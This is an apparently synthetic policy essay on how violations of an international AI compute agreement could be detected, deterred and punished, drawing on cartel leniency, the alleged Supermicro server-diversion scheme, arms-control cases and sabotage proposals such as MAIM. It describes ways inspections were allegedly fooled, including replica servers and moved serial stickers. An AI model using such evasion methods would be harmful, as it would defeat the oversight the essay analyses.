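Competition authorities also offer leniency by reducing or waiving the fine for the first cartel member to confess. Suppose two companies are secretly sharing a forbidden training run, and each faces a $1 billion fine if the other confesses first. A company that sees a 40% chance of its partner confessing first expects to lose $400 million by keeping quiet. If it expects to gain less than that from the project, it should confess, and its partner can make the same calculation.

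Le Coq and Spagnolo report a laboratory experiment in which this distrust accounted for most of the deterrence. When leniency was available, high fines strongly discouraged cartels even if there was no chance that anyone outside would detect them. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found that 20 years of American cases were consistent with better detection and deterrence under leniency. But leniency seems to need more help from investigators in the real world than in the laboratory. Economists have estimated that 80–90% of applicants for leniency from the US Justice Department came forward only after it had opened an investigation.

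Authorities can come to depend too much on confessions. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a paper for the OECD, cites a review of the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017. All but two of the investigations had begun with a company seeking immunity. But between 2015 and 2021, leniency applications fell by 58% in OECD countries, most of which are rich. Lapenta's suggested reasons include private lawsuits against companies that confess, and authorities' neglect of other ways to find cartels, which gives companies less to fear from staying silent.

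Peru's experience suggests that incomplete immunity discourages people from confessing. Its competition law offered leniency from 1996, but people who confessed could still face criminal prosecution, and nobody applied. Peru removed the criminal penalty in 2008, received its first application in 2012 and had received 27 by 2022. Galano and García Oré caution that other changes may have contributed to the increase. An AI agreement would have the same problem on a larger scale, because a manager might confess in one country and face arrest in another. The parties would need to promise in advance to honor each other's grants of immunity.

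Leniency would do little about a company that cheats alone, but chip smuggling takes many participants. A single scheme may need a seller, a front company, brokers, a shipping firm and a buyer, any of whom could be the first to report it.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming that it would use them itself. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

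To fool Supermicro's own compliance staff, the conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. They used some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that visit, a surveillance camera recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers.

The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The Taiwan manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment.

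For an AI agreement, the dummy servers are the most worrying detail. They were meant to defeat both the company's audit and the government's inspection, so the two checks were less independent than they might look. An inspector could have exposed the trick by choosing a few servers at random and switching them on.

The case was also slow. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, nearly two and a half years before the arrests. That may be fast enough to punish smugglers, but it is more than twice the 12-month response window in Gan's model.

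Prosecutors charged individuals but not Supermicro itself. Each defendant originally faced up to 30 years in prison on three counts, which should frighten most executives. But the company says the case has not affected its operations. Not charging the company is fair if its sales staff deceived it. Still, a company that keeps the revenue from diverted sales has less reason to check its customers carefully.

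### Are civil penalties too weak?

Alperovitch (2026), in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, argues that the United States relies too heavily on criminal prosecution, which requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and should make more use of civil penalties, which require less evidence. The government could fine a company, take away its right to export, exclude it from public contracts and publicly name it as a violator.

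Under the deterrence condition from earlier, the standard of proof could matter a lot. Suppose investigators detect a third of violations but can prove only a quarter of those to the criminal standard. The chance of punishment is then about 8%, and the loss has to be 11 times the gain to deter a violation. If they could prove three quarters of the detected cases to the civil standard, the chance would rise to 25%, and a loss of three times the gain would be enough. A lower standard would also penalize more innocent companies, so it suits fines better than prison.

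The maximum civil fine for export violations is already large on paper. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For $2.5 billion of servers, the fine could be $5 billion. If a smuggler's profit were 10% of the sale price, even a 5% chance of paying the full fine would cancel out the profit.

However, a front company with a rented warehouse cannot pay $5 billion. The government can collect large fines only from chip makers, server makers and cloud companies, so it has to hold them responsible for checking their customers. Alperovitch also supports technology that would let chip makers locate their chips after a sale. This would improve detection and make it harder for sellers to claim they did not know where the chips had gone.

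### Fines under AI laws

Existing AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They do not limit how much compute a company may use, but their fines are a useful guide to the penalties legislators have been willing to impose on AI companies.

The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Fines of up to 7% apply to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring.) California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's legislature originally passed limits of $10 million and $30 million.

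A fine does not take away a technical lead. If a company pays the fine and keeps its gain, the deterrence condition becomes simpler: the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed the gain. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the laws could deter violations worth up to these amounts:

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred if punishment is certain | Largest gain deterred if one violation in three leads to the fine |
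|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $500 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $330,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $330,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $3 million | $1 million |

Nobody knows exactly what a lead in AI is worth, but if it raised this company's revenue by just 2% for one year, it would bring in $1 billion. The European fine could deter the company from seeking that money only if the chance of punishment exceeded 67%. The American fines would be trivial, even if prosecutors could prove a hundred separate violations. If the lead were worth $10 billion, none of the fines would be enough.

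Regulators can deter much more if they also take away the gain. If the company had to delete the forbidden model and lost its whole $10 billion advantage, the European fine could deter it if the chance of punishment were 87%. For a gain of $1 billion, a 40% chance would be enough. The Commission can already order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost a company far more than the fine. But if the company has already used the model to improve its other systems, deleting or withdrawing it will not remove the whole advantage.

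Authorities can also set fines too low because they overestimate how often they catch violators. Peru's competition authority sets fines partly by dividing the illegal profit by the chance of detection, and its 2013 guidelines recommended assuming a chance between 41% and 60%. At an assumed 50%, the fine is twice the profit. If the true chance is 25%, as Galano and García Oré estimate, a cartel can expect to pay only half its profit in fines.

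Prison may deter managers better than fines deter companies. A violation might earn the company billions and the manager only a bonus, but the manager would serve the prison sentence. An AI agreement could therefore require each country to criminalize serious violations and have a named executive sign every declaration.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, propose "whole-lab inspection" to improve detection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could walk through laboratories and data centers, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing jobs, but could not change anything. AI systems would help them search the files.

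The proposal's main advantage is that it needs no new technology. Many AI companies already record most of what their staff and computers do, and could give inspectors access to those records. To learn whether an experiment was meant to make a model safer or more capable, inspectors could read the plan and ask the researcher. They could so enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research by themselves. Foreign inspectors would also be less likely than domestic regulators to overlook a violation that the host government wanted.

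The obvious objection is that inspectors would learn the companies' secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that determined states can steal most of these secrets anyway, by hacking the companies or bribing their staff. This is probably true of many secrets, but a thief gets only part of the information and can't ask the engineers to explain it. If a follower's inspectors had already reported what the leader knows, the follower would catch up sooner after breaking a pause than it does in Gan's model, and the leader would have less time to respond. A hidden project could also use this knowledge.

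Choussat and Khoja also compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads. But inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build them, whereas whole-lab inspectors would have to read the code. The parties could reduce the risk of leaks by limiting what inspectors may copy and barring them from working on AI for several years afterward, but the inspectors would still remember what they had read.

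Inspectors may also be afraid to enter the host country. Pharmaceutical Technology, a trade publication, reported a German industry association's claim that many German drug inspectors were refusing to visit China because of its broadly worded espionage law. China had not arrested any Western drug inspectors, but it had arrested a Japanese drug company executive on suspicion of spying. Whole-lab inspectors would collect far more sensitive information than drug inspectors do. They would need legal immunity like that of Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors, and the host country would have to respect it.

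Choussat and Khoja would rely on chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to find hidden projects, which inspectors would not visit. These sources may be enough to find very large projects, but the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could still hide about 1.5 million H100e. Whole-lab inspection is therefore a strong check on companies but a much weaker one on a government that runs its own secret laboratory.

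Choussat and Khoja suggest that if a country refused access, its rival could slow it down with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. These measures would punish the state along with the company, and could provoke retaliation.

### When a government protects its company

A company may cheat with its government's help, combining its own skills with the state's protection. Domestic courts will not fine it, and its staff cannot safely report the violation to anyone. Alperovitch notes that Chinese law can compel any company operating in China to cooperate with the military and intelligence services. If such a company cheats, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it volunteered, obeyed an order or acted alone.

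Even open purchases can be hard to punish across borders. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year. One buyer belonged to China's industry ministry. The buyers left public records because the restriction is in American law, not Chinese law. Such purchases would be easier to punish under an agreement that required both governments to treat the same acts as crimes.

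### When a government fails to police its companies

A government can also fail to enforce the rules without meaning to cheat. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department stopped enforcing a rule that had required licenses for chip sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, without saying whether the requirement still applied. It did not issue guidance that such sales needed a license until May 31, 2026, and it let the buyers keep using the chips they already had. Nobody has published the number of chips involved. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, an American think tank that favors strict controls, calls for a congressional investigation.

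The United States had no reason to help China get around U.S. controls, so the gap was probably a mistake or a side effect of changing policy. Under an AI agreement, a similar gap might benefit the government that left it open. Its rival would see forbidden work going on for a year and would have little reason to believe the gap was an accident.

### Who is responsible?

Under articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what a private company does on its instructions or under its direction or control. This rule alone is a poor basis for an AI agreement, because proving who gave the orders could take years and might expose an informant.

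Some treaties go further. The Outer Space Treaty makes each government responsible for its country's activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires it to authorize and supervise them. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges members to apply its bans to people and companies through their own criminal law. An AI agreement could combine both approaches and give each government a deadline for dealing with a violation once it knows about one:

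| Situation | Who answers for it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A company cheats and its government acts in time | The company | The government stops the work, prosecutes and lets foreign inspectors check the result |
| The government misses the deadline or has no adequate law | The company and the government | The other parties can demand wider inspections and a cut in the country's permitted compute |
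| The government ordered, helped or concealed the violation | The government | The other parties treat it as the state's own violation |
| The company works in another country | The host government and the company's home government | The host stops the machines, and the home government acts against the company |

With a deadline, the other parties would only have to show that they had told a government about the violation and that the work had continued. They would not have to prove what the government knew. The deadline for stopping the machines would have to be much shorter than the response window, perhaps a day for a declared data center, while a trial could take years.

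A government could still abuse the rule by letting a company cheat, closing the project when someone noticed, and claiming credit for enforcement. To discourage this, the parties could require every country to give up twice the compute involved in any violation on its territory, whoever was to blame. That would be hard on a government whose companies had deceived it, but it could recover its losses from them in its own courts.

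## Would a proven violation bring a response?

A violation that everyone knows about can still go unpunished. Fred Iklé, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, examined this problem in *After Detection*, a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*.

### Iklé's argument

Experts at the time were working mainly on how to detect violations such as secret nuclear tests. Iklé pointed out that a government tempted to cheat also thinks about what will happen if it gets caught. Even near-certain detection won't deter a government that believes it can discourage the others from responding, get around their response or put up with it. It might threaten war, offer a small concession or live with sanctions. In the deterrence condition used earlier, threats and concessions lower the chance of a response, and being able to live with sanctions means the loss is small.

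In an earlier RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé distinguished four consequences that a violator might face: hostile world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further. Restoring that situation may be a weak punishment. If the injured country merely resumes its own AI development, the violator loses the benefits of the agreement but keeps any lead it has gained. Losing the agreement hurts a government that valued it, but hardly affects one that signed only to slow its rivals.

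Iklé also feared that democracies would prefer to doubt the evidence. A government that announces a violation has to admit that its agreement failed, and may have to ask voters to pay for new weapons. If the evidence is at all ambiguous, the government's opponents can say it is exaggerating. In 1936, for example, the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told Parliament that if he had campaigned for rearmament a few years earlier, when Germany was already rearming in violation of the Treaty of Versailles, nothing would have made him more certain to lose the election.

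### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help direct a nationwide missile defense, which the treaty banned. In the summer of 1983, American satellites revealed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and facing across Siberia. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites, a use the treaty permitted.

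That October, William Clark, President Reagan's national security adviser, sent him a senator's article on Soviet cheating. The subject line of the covering memorandum, *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1983), ended with "So What?" In January 1984, the administration told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, but for two years it did little except protest. In May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the SALT agreements' limits on long-range weapons, citing Soviet violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* cited the long American debate over the radar and a new Soviet missile as proof that detection does not guarantee a swift response.

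The Soviet Union stopped building the radar in October 1987. Two months later it signed another arms treaty with the United States, although the radar was still standing. In 1988 the United States said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar had been a violation all along.

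The response eventually worked, six years after detection, probably largely because Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted further agreements. The United States could put pressure on him over the radar by withholding them. It is much less clear that the same pressure would have moved his predecessors.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It let them test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. According to American intelligence officials, Russia used this exception as cover when it fired the 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself, but together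 they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

American officials believed the tests had begun by 2008. They raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and announced a violation in July 2014, but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, partly to protect their sources. Russia denied the violation and said the charge was too vague to answer. By late 2017 it had deployed the missile. In December 2017 the United States imposed sanctions on two companies involved in making it. A year later NATO's members jointly declared Russia in violation. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019 that it would leave the treaty, which ended that August.

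In Iklé's terms, the United States had restored the situation that would have existed without a treaty. It tested a ground-launched missile within weeks. Punishing Russia may not have been the only motive, since American officials also wanted such missiles to counter China, which the treaty had never bound. Russia kept the 9M729, and in October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing it at Ukraine.

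### Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors soon confirmed that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years, but Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate first, and the IAEA's governing board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 24, 2005. The board referred the case to the United Nations Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions on December 23, fifteen months after the finding.

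Despite these sanctions and several later rounds, Iran increased its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a few hundred to about 19,000. American and European restrictions on its oil and banks did far more damage from 2012. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. From 2019 Iran steadily exceeded them. A threat of sanctions works poorly if the target expects to be sanctioned whether or not it complies.

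The response in 2025 was far quicker. On June 12 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Israel had planned its attack long before the board voted, so the finding was not the main cause. On August 28 the three European governments triggered a "snapback" clause in the Security Council resolution that had endorsed the 2015 deal. The clause restores the old UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, and any permanent member can veto that vote. Russia and China tried and failed to delay the sanctions, which returned at the end of September, but both countries refused to recognize them.

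The bombing was a quick response to the violation and badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but it also made it harder to find out what remained of the program. Iran then restricted inspections, and by November the IAEA still could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

### What made some responses faster?

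| Case | Formal charge or finding | First costly response | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | January 1984 | May 1986: United States drops the SALT limits | 28 months | Soviet Union agrees in 1989 to dismantle it |
| 9M729 missile | July 2014 | December 2017: sanctions on two companies | 41 months | Russia keeps the missile |
| Iran, first finding | September 2005 | December 2006: UN sanctions | 15 months | Iran accepts limits in 2015, which later break down |
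| Iran, second finding | June 2025 | June 2025: Israeli attack | 1 day | Heavy damage, but inspectors lose track of uranium |

The two quickest measures were the attack of June 2025 and the snapback. Israel had planned the attack in advance, and diplomats had negotiated the snapback clause ten years before anyone used it. In the slower cases, governments began discussing a response only after they had found the violation.

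They also had less reason to hurry. Hardly anyone thought an unfinished radar or a few missile batteries would soon decide a war, whereas Israel regarded an Iranian bomb as a threat to its existence. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, includes such differences in stakes and resolve among its questions for studying past violations. Its *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* answers Iklé by applying these questions to Versailles, Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea, and lists possible responses ranging from inaction and accommodation to sanctions and military action.

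Secrecy and disagreement slowed the other responses. The United States could not easily persuade its allies about a missile it wouldn't name, and the Security Council could act against Iran only with the consent of Russia and China.

The most worrying difference for an AI agreement is that Iran, unlike the Soviet Union and Russia, had no nuclear weapons. Nobody bombed the Soviet radar or the Russian missile factories, or seriously proposed to. The main parties to an AI agreement would be nuclear powers with large economies, so the cases where the response was slow are the better precedents.

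Only one of the four findings in the table brought a punishing response within the 12-month window in Gan's model. If the chance of a timely response were one in four, even certain detection would deter a government only if its loss from being punished were at least three times its gain from cheating. With a 47% chance of detection, the earlier central estimate for a secret project, the loss would have to be about 7.5 times the gain. Four well-known cases are far too few to establish a rate, but they give little reason to assume that a response is certain.

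### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's Plan A tries to solve this problem by preparing the response in advance. The United States and China would enter a state of mutually assured compute destruction, in which each could destroy the other's new data centers. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

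In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal collapses, each side can send troops to seize the other's machines. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Daniel Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy their own chips to prevent their capture, so the machines would be lost either way. Each side could also stop the other's chips by withholding the encrypted messages mentioned earlier. Kokotajlo recommends both methods because some politicians distrust a technical switch that might have a hidden flaw, while others are reluctant to build data centers abroad.

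The foreign sites are meant to make war less likely. If China had to fire missiles at data centers in Northern Virginia, next to Washington, the United States would probably retaliate for much more than the loss of its chips. And if both sides lost the compute they had built since the deal, a new race to superintelligence would start with roughly as much compute as they had when the old one stopped, instead of 100 times as much.

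Not everyone thinks another country would agree to host such sites. *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* quotes one reader who could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if they had been chosen as a soft target for the United States. Kokotajlo replies that the parties could pick another country, and that many countries might want the money and influence.

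Destroying the data centers would do so much economic damage that governments would do it only as a last resort, if they feared something even worse. Kokotajlo considers this an advantage, because neither side should be able to threaten the other's economy over a tariff. For lesser disputes, governments would use ordinary diplomacy. Suppose a Chinese company began to develop AI that keeps learning on the job, and American officials thought this would defeat existing safety methods. They could ask China's regulator to stop the work, and if it refused, they could impose tariffs or export controls.

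### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation stops a country from launching a nuclear attack, but in Plan A it could stop a country from punishing a violation. China would know that if it destroyed America's data centers, it would lose its own.

A simple model shows what the injured government has to consider. It should destroy the data centers if

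chance that the violation is real × chance that destruction stops it × harm it would do > cost of responding

Suppose that the harm from an unanswered violation would be 400 and the cost of losing its own data centers 100. (The numbers are only illustrative.) If the government is certain of the violation and has an 80% chance of stopping it, the response is worthwhile. Changing any one of the assumptions can reverse this:

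| Situation | Expected harm prevented | Cost of responding | Worth responding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain evidence, early response | 320 | 100 | Yes |
| Evidence only 25% likely to be right | 80 | 100 | No |
| Late response, with a 20% chance of success | 80 | 100 | No |
| Economy four times as dependent on AI | 320 | 400 | No |

Davidson expects the economic cost of responding to become enormous. The responder would have to destroy chip factories too, so that the cheater couldn't quickly build more data centers, along with the robots that could rebuild those factories. By the late 2030s, these targets would make up most of the physical economy in the scenario. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the US government to loosen export controls. Companies would fight much harder against a decision to destroy nearly everything they owned.

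If the cheater had already copied its models elsewhere, the responder would give up its own data centers without removing the cheater's lead.

China would have a further reason to hesitate. In Plan A's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal. The United States has 80% of this stored compute and China has 8%. If both sides destroyed everything they could reach, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. An American threat would be easier to believe, since destruction would increase America's advantage.

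Responding to a violation becomes even harder with three powers. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe by itself. Europe and China could then break the agreement together, and the United States could not destroy all the machines involved.

### The reply from Plan A's side

Kokotajlo agrees that governments would have a huge amount to lose by responding and might not do it. In the interview, he imagines a new American president who favors AI, after several years of good progress in safety research. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think it will probably be fine. The United States goes ahead, and the other governments are "too chicken" to destroy the data centers over a danger that may never materialize.

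Kokotajlo answers that even this would be better than having no agreement. The world would have gained several years to study the risks, and the other governments would have held back only because they thought the danger was fairly small. They would respond if they expected the United States to use superintelligence to conquer them.

That is a reasonable defense of the plan as a whole, but it concedes much of Davidson's point about deterrence. The threat works best against a violation that terrifies everyone. A careful cheater would prefer a violation that looked probably harmless, or would present it that way. Another critic of the plan argues that radar can show that nuclear missiles are on their way, but the signs of a dangerous AI project might be more like the opinions of a panel of experts who often disagree.

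Kokotajlo calls Davidson's alternative, freezing compute and letting algorithms improve, "very reasonable". But he prefers to let compute grow, because compute can be destroyed if the deal fails, while better algorithms can't be uninvented. Extra compute would also let companies use safer methods that need ten times as much compute. The disagreement is mainly about whether governments would destroy the compute if the deal failed. If they wouldn't, the extra compute would make the failure more dangerous.

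### Sabotage without an agreement

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state made an aggressive attempt to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals could start by secretly degrading its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centers. The three thought the major AI powers were already in this situation, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They recommended that states make this deterrence more stable, for example by telling one another how they would escalate and by building data centers far from cities.

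*Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* describes mutually assured compute destruction as a version of MAIM. The main difference is that under Plan A, both sides would consent, deliberately exposing their data centers and agreeing on what each could do to them. Under MAIM, a state would attack machines on its rival's territory without the rival having promised to accept the attack.

Covert sabotage is a more credible threat than destroying half the economy. It needs no Security Council vote, and the saboteur doesn't automatically lose its own data centers. But past sabotage has mostly just delayed its targets. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them and went on expanding its enrichment plant. A year's delay might be valuable in a race to superintelligence, but the victim would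 also learn to protect its next project better.

Critics also object that no one has defined what counts as a violation. AI progress is gradual, and a state might not know whether its rival was making a bid for dominance or just training the next commercial model. Supporters can reply that nuclear powers have deterred one another for decades without exact red lines. But nuclear deterrence mostly relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, which is hard to mistake, while under MAIM a state would have to attack first, based on a forecast.

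Bombing a nuclear power's data centers, the final step, could also start a nuclear war, so the threat is hard to believe and dangerous to carry out. The early steps rely on sabotage, which deters nobody if it goes unnoticed, and a government whose training run fails may blame its own engineers. Rivals also can't sabotage a project they haven't found, so these threats do not reduce the need for detection.

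### Automatic, graduated and discretionary responses

Davidson suggests that as compute grows, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centers when they detect a violation, without human approval. A cheater could no longer hope that the other side's leaders would hesitate. Under the earlier deterrence condition, making a response certain instead of 50% likely would halve the detection probability needed to deter cheating.

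A false alarm would also trigger an automatic response. The earlier procedure of three successive checks would result in a false finding of violation about once a century. If that finding automatically set off the destruction of both sides' data centers, the chance of destroying them by mistake within ten years would be about 10%. But there might be no time for the third check, a visit by inspectors. An automatic system that relied on the first two checks would produce about one false finding a year, so it would probably destroy the data centers within a year or two, even if everyone complied.

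Automatic responses are much safer if the parties can reverse them. A chip that stops because it received no message can start again, and governments can lift sanctions. Reversible responses would still carry risks, because hospitals and power grids may depend on the chips by then, and a government whose chips suddenly stopped might think it was under attack.

| Kind of response | Would a cheater expect it? | Harm after a false alarm |
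|---|---|---|
| Automatic and irreversible, such as AI-controlled strikes | Yes, unless it can disable the system | Enormous and permanent |
| Automatic and reversible, such as a temporary shutdown or snapback sanctions | Mostly, if the parties test it regularly | Lost work, and perhaps a crisis |
| Graduated, from questions to inspections to penalties | The early steps, yes; the severe ones, less so | Small at first, larger with each step |
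| Discretionary, such as sabotage or leaving the agreement | Only if the responder would gain by it | Small if leaders wait for proof, large if they panic |

Graduated responses suit ambiguous evidence, but a cheater can use each step to gain time. Iran negotiated for years while building centrifuges. The parties can limit this by setting a deadline for each step. If the suspect has not allowed an inspection by the deadline, the next step follows.

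A sensible agreement would therefore make responses automatic when they are easy to carry out and reverse, and leave destructive ones to political leaders. For example, confirmed tampering with a monitor could trigger an immediate shutdown of the chips at that site, and a refused inspection could halt all deliveries of new chips to the country. Some response would then be nearly certain, though not the most severe one. Whether that would deter a country would depend on how much it could gain by cheating.

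### Explaining the evidence away

These rules apply only once somebody accepts that a violation has taken place. In many of the failures that Plan A's team imagines, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve a safety argument because they want it to be true, or a leader decides it is time to go ahead. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that poor decisions by regulators were the team's "number one concern".

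This is a version of Iklé's worry about democracies, and it applies to other governments too. Evidence of cheating can nearly always be explained innocently, for example as a bookkeeping error or an unusual but harmless experiment. Officials who negotiated the agreement, or whose economy depends on it, have good reason to accept such an explanation. One critic of Plan A proposes that officials commit themselves to telling the truth even when it is against their interests. That would do no harm, but the officials who most need to make this promise are also the most likely to break it.

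It would help more if a technical panel, rather than governments, first judged whether the evidence met a standard set in advance, and published its finding before any government had decided how to respond. American law already requires something similar. The State Department has to report to Congress every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements, and the United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in one of these reports. Publication didn't produce a quick response, but it made the charge hard to drop.

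The agreement could also copy the snapback clause. If the panel found a violation, the agreed penalties would take effect after a fixed time unless the injured government formally canceled them and gave its reasons. A government that wanted to doubt the evidence would have to do so publicly. The 30 days allowed for Iran would be reasonable for a slow secret project, but if a declared data center were misused, its machines would have to stop before anyone argued about the evidence.
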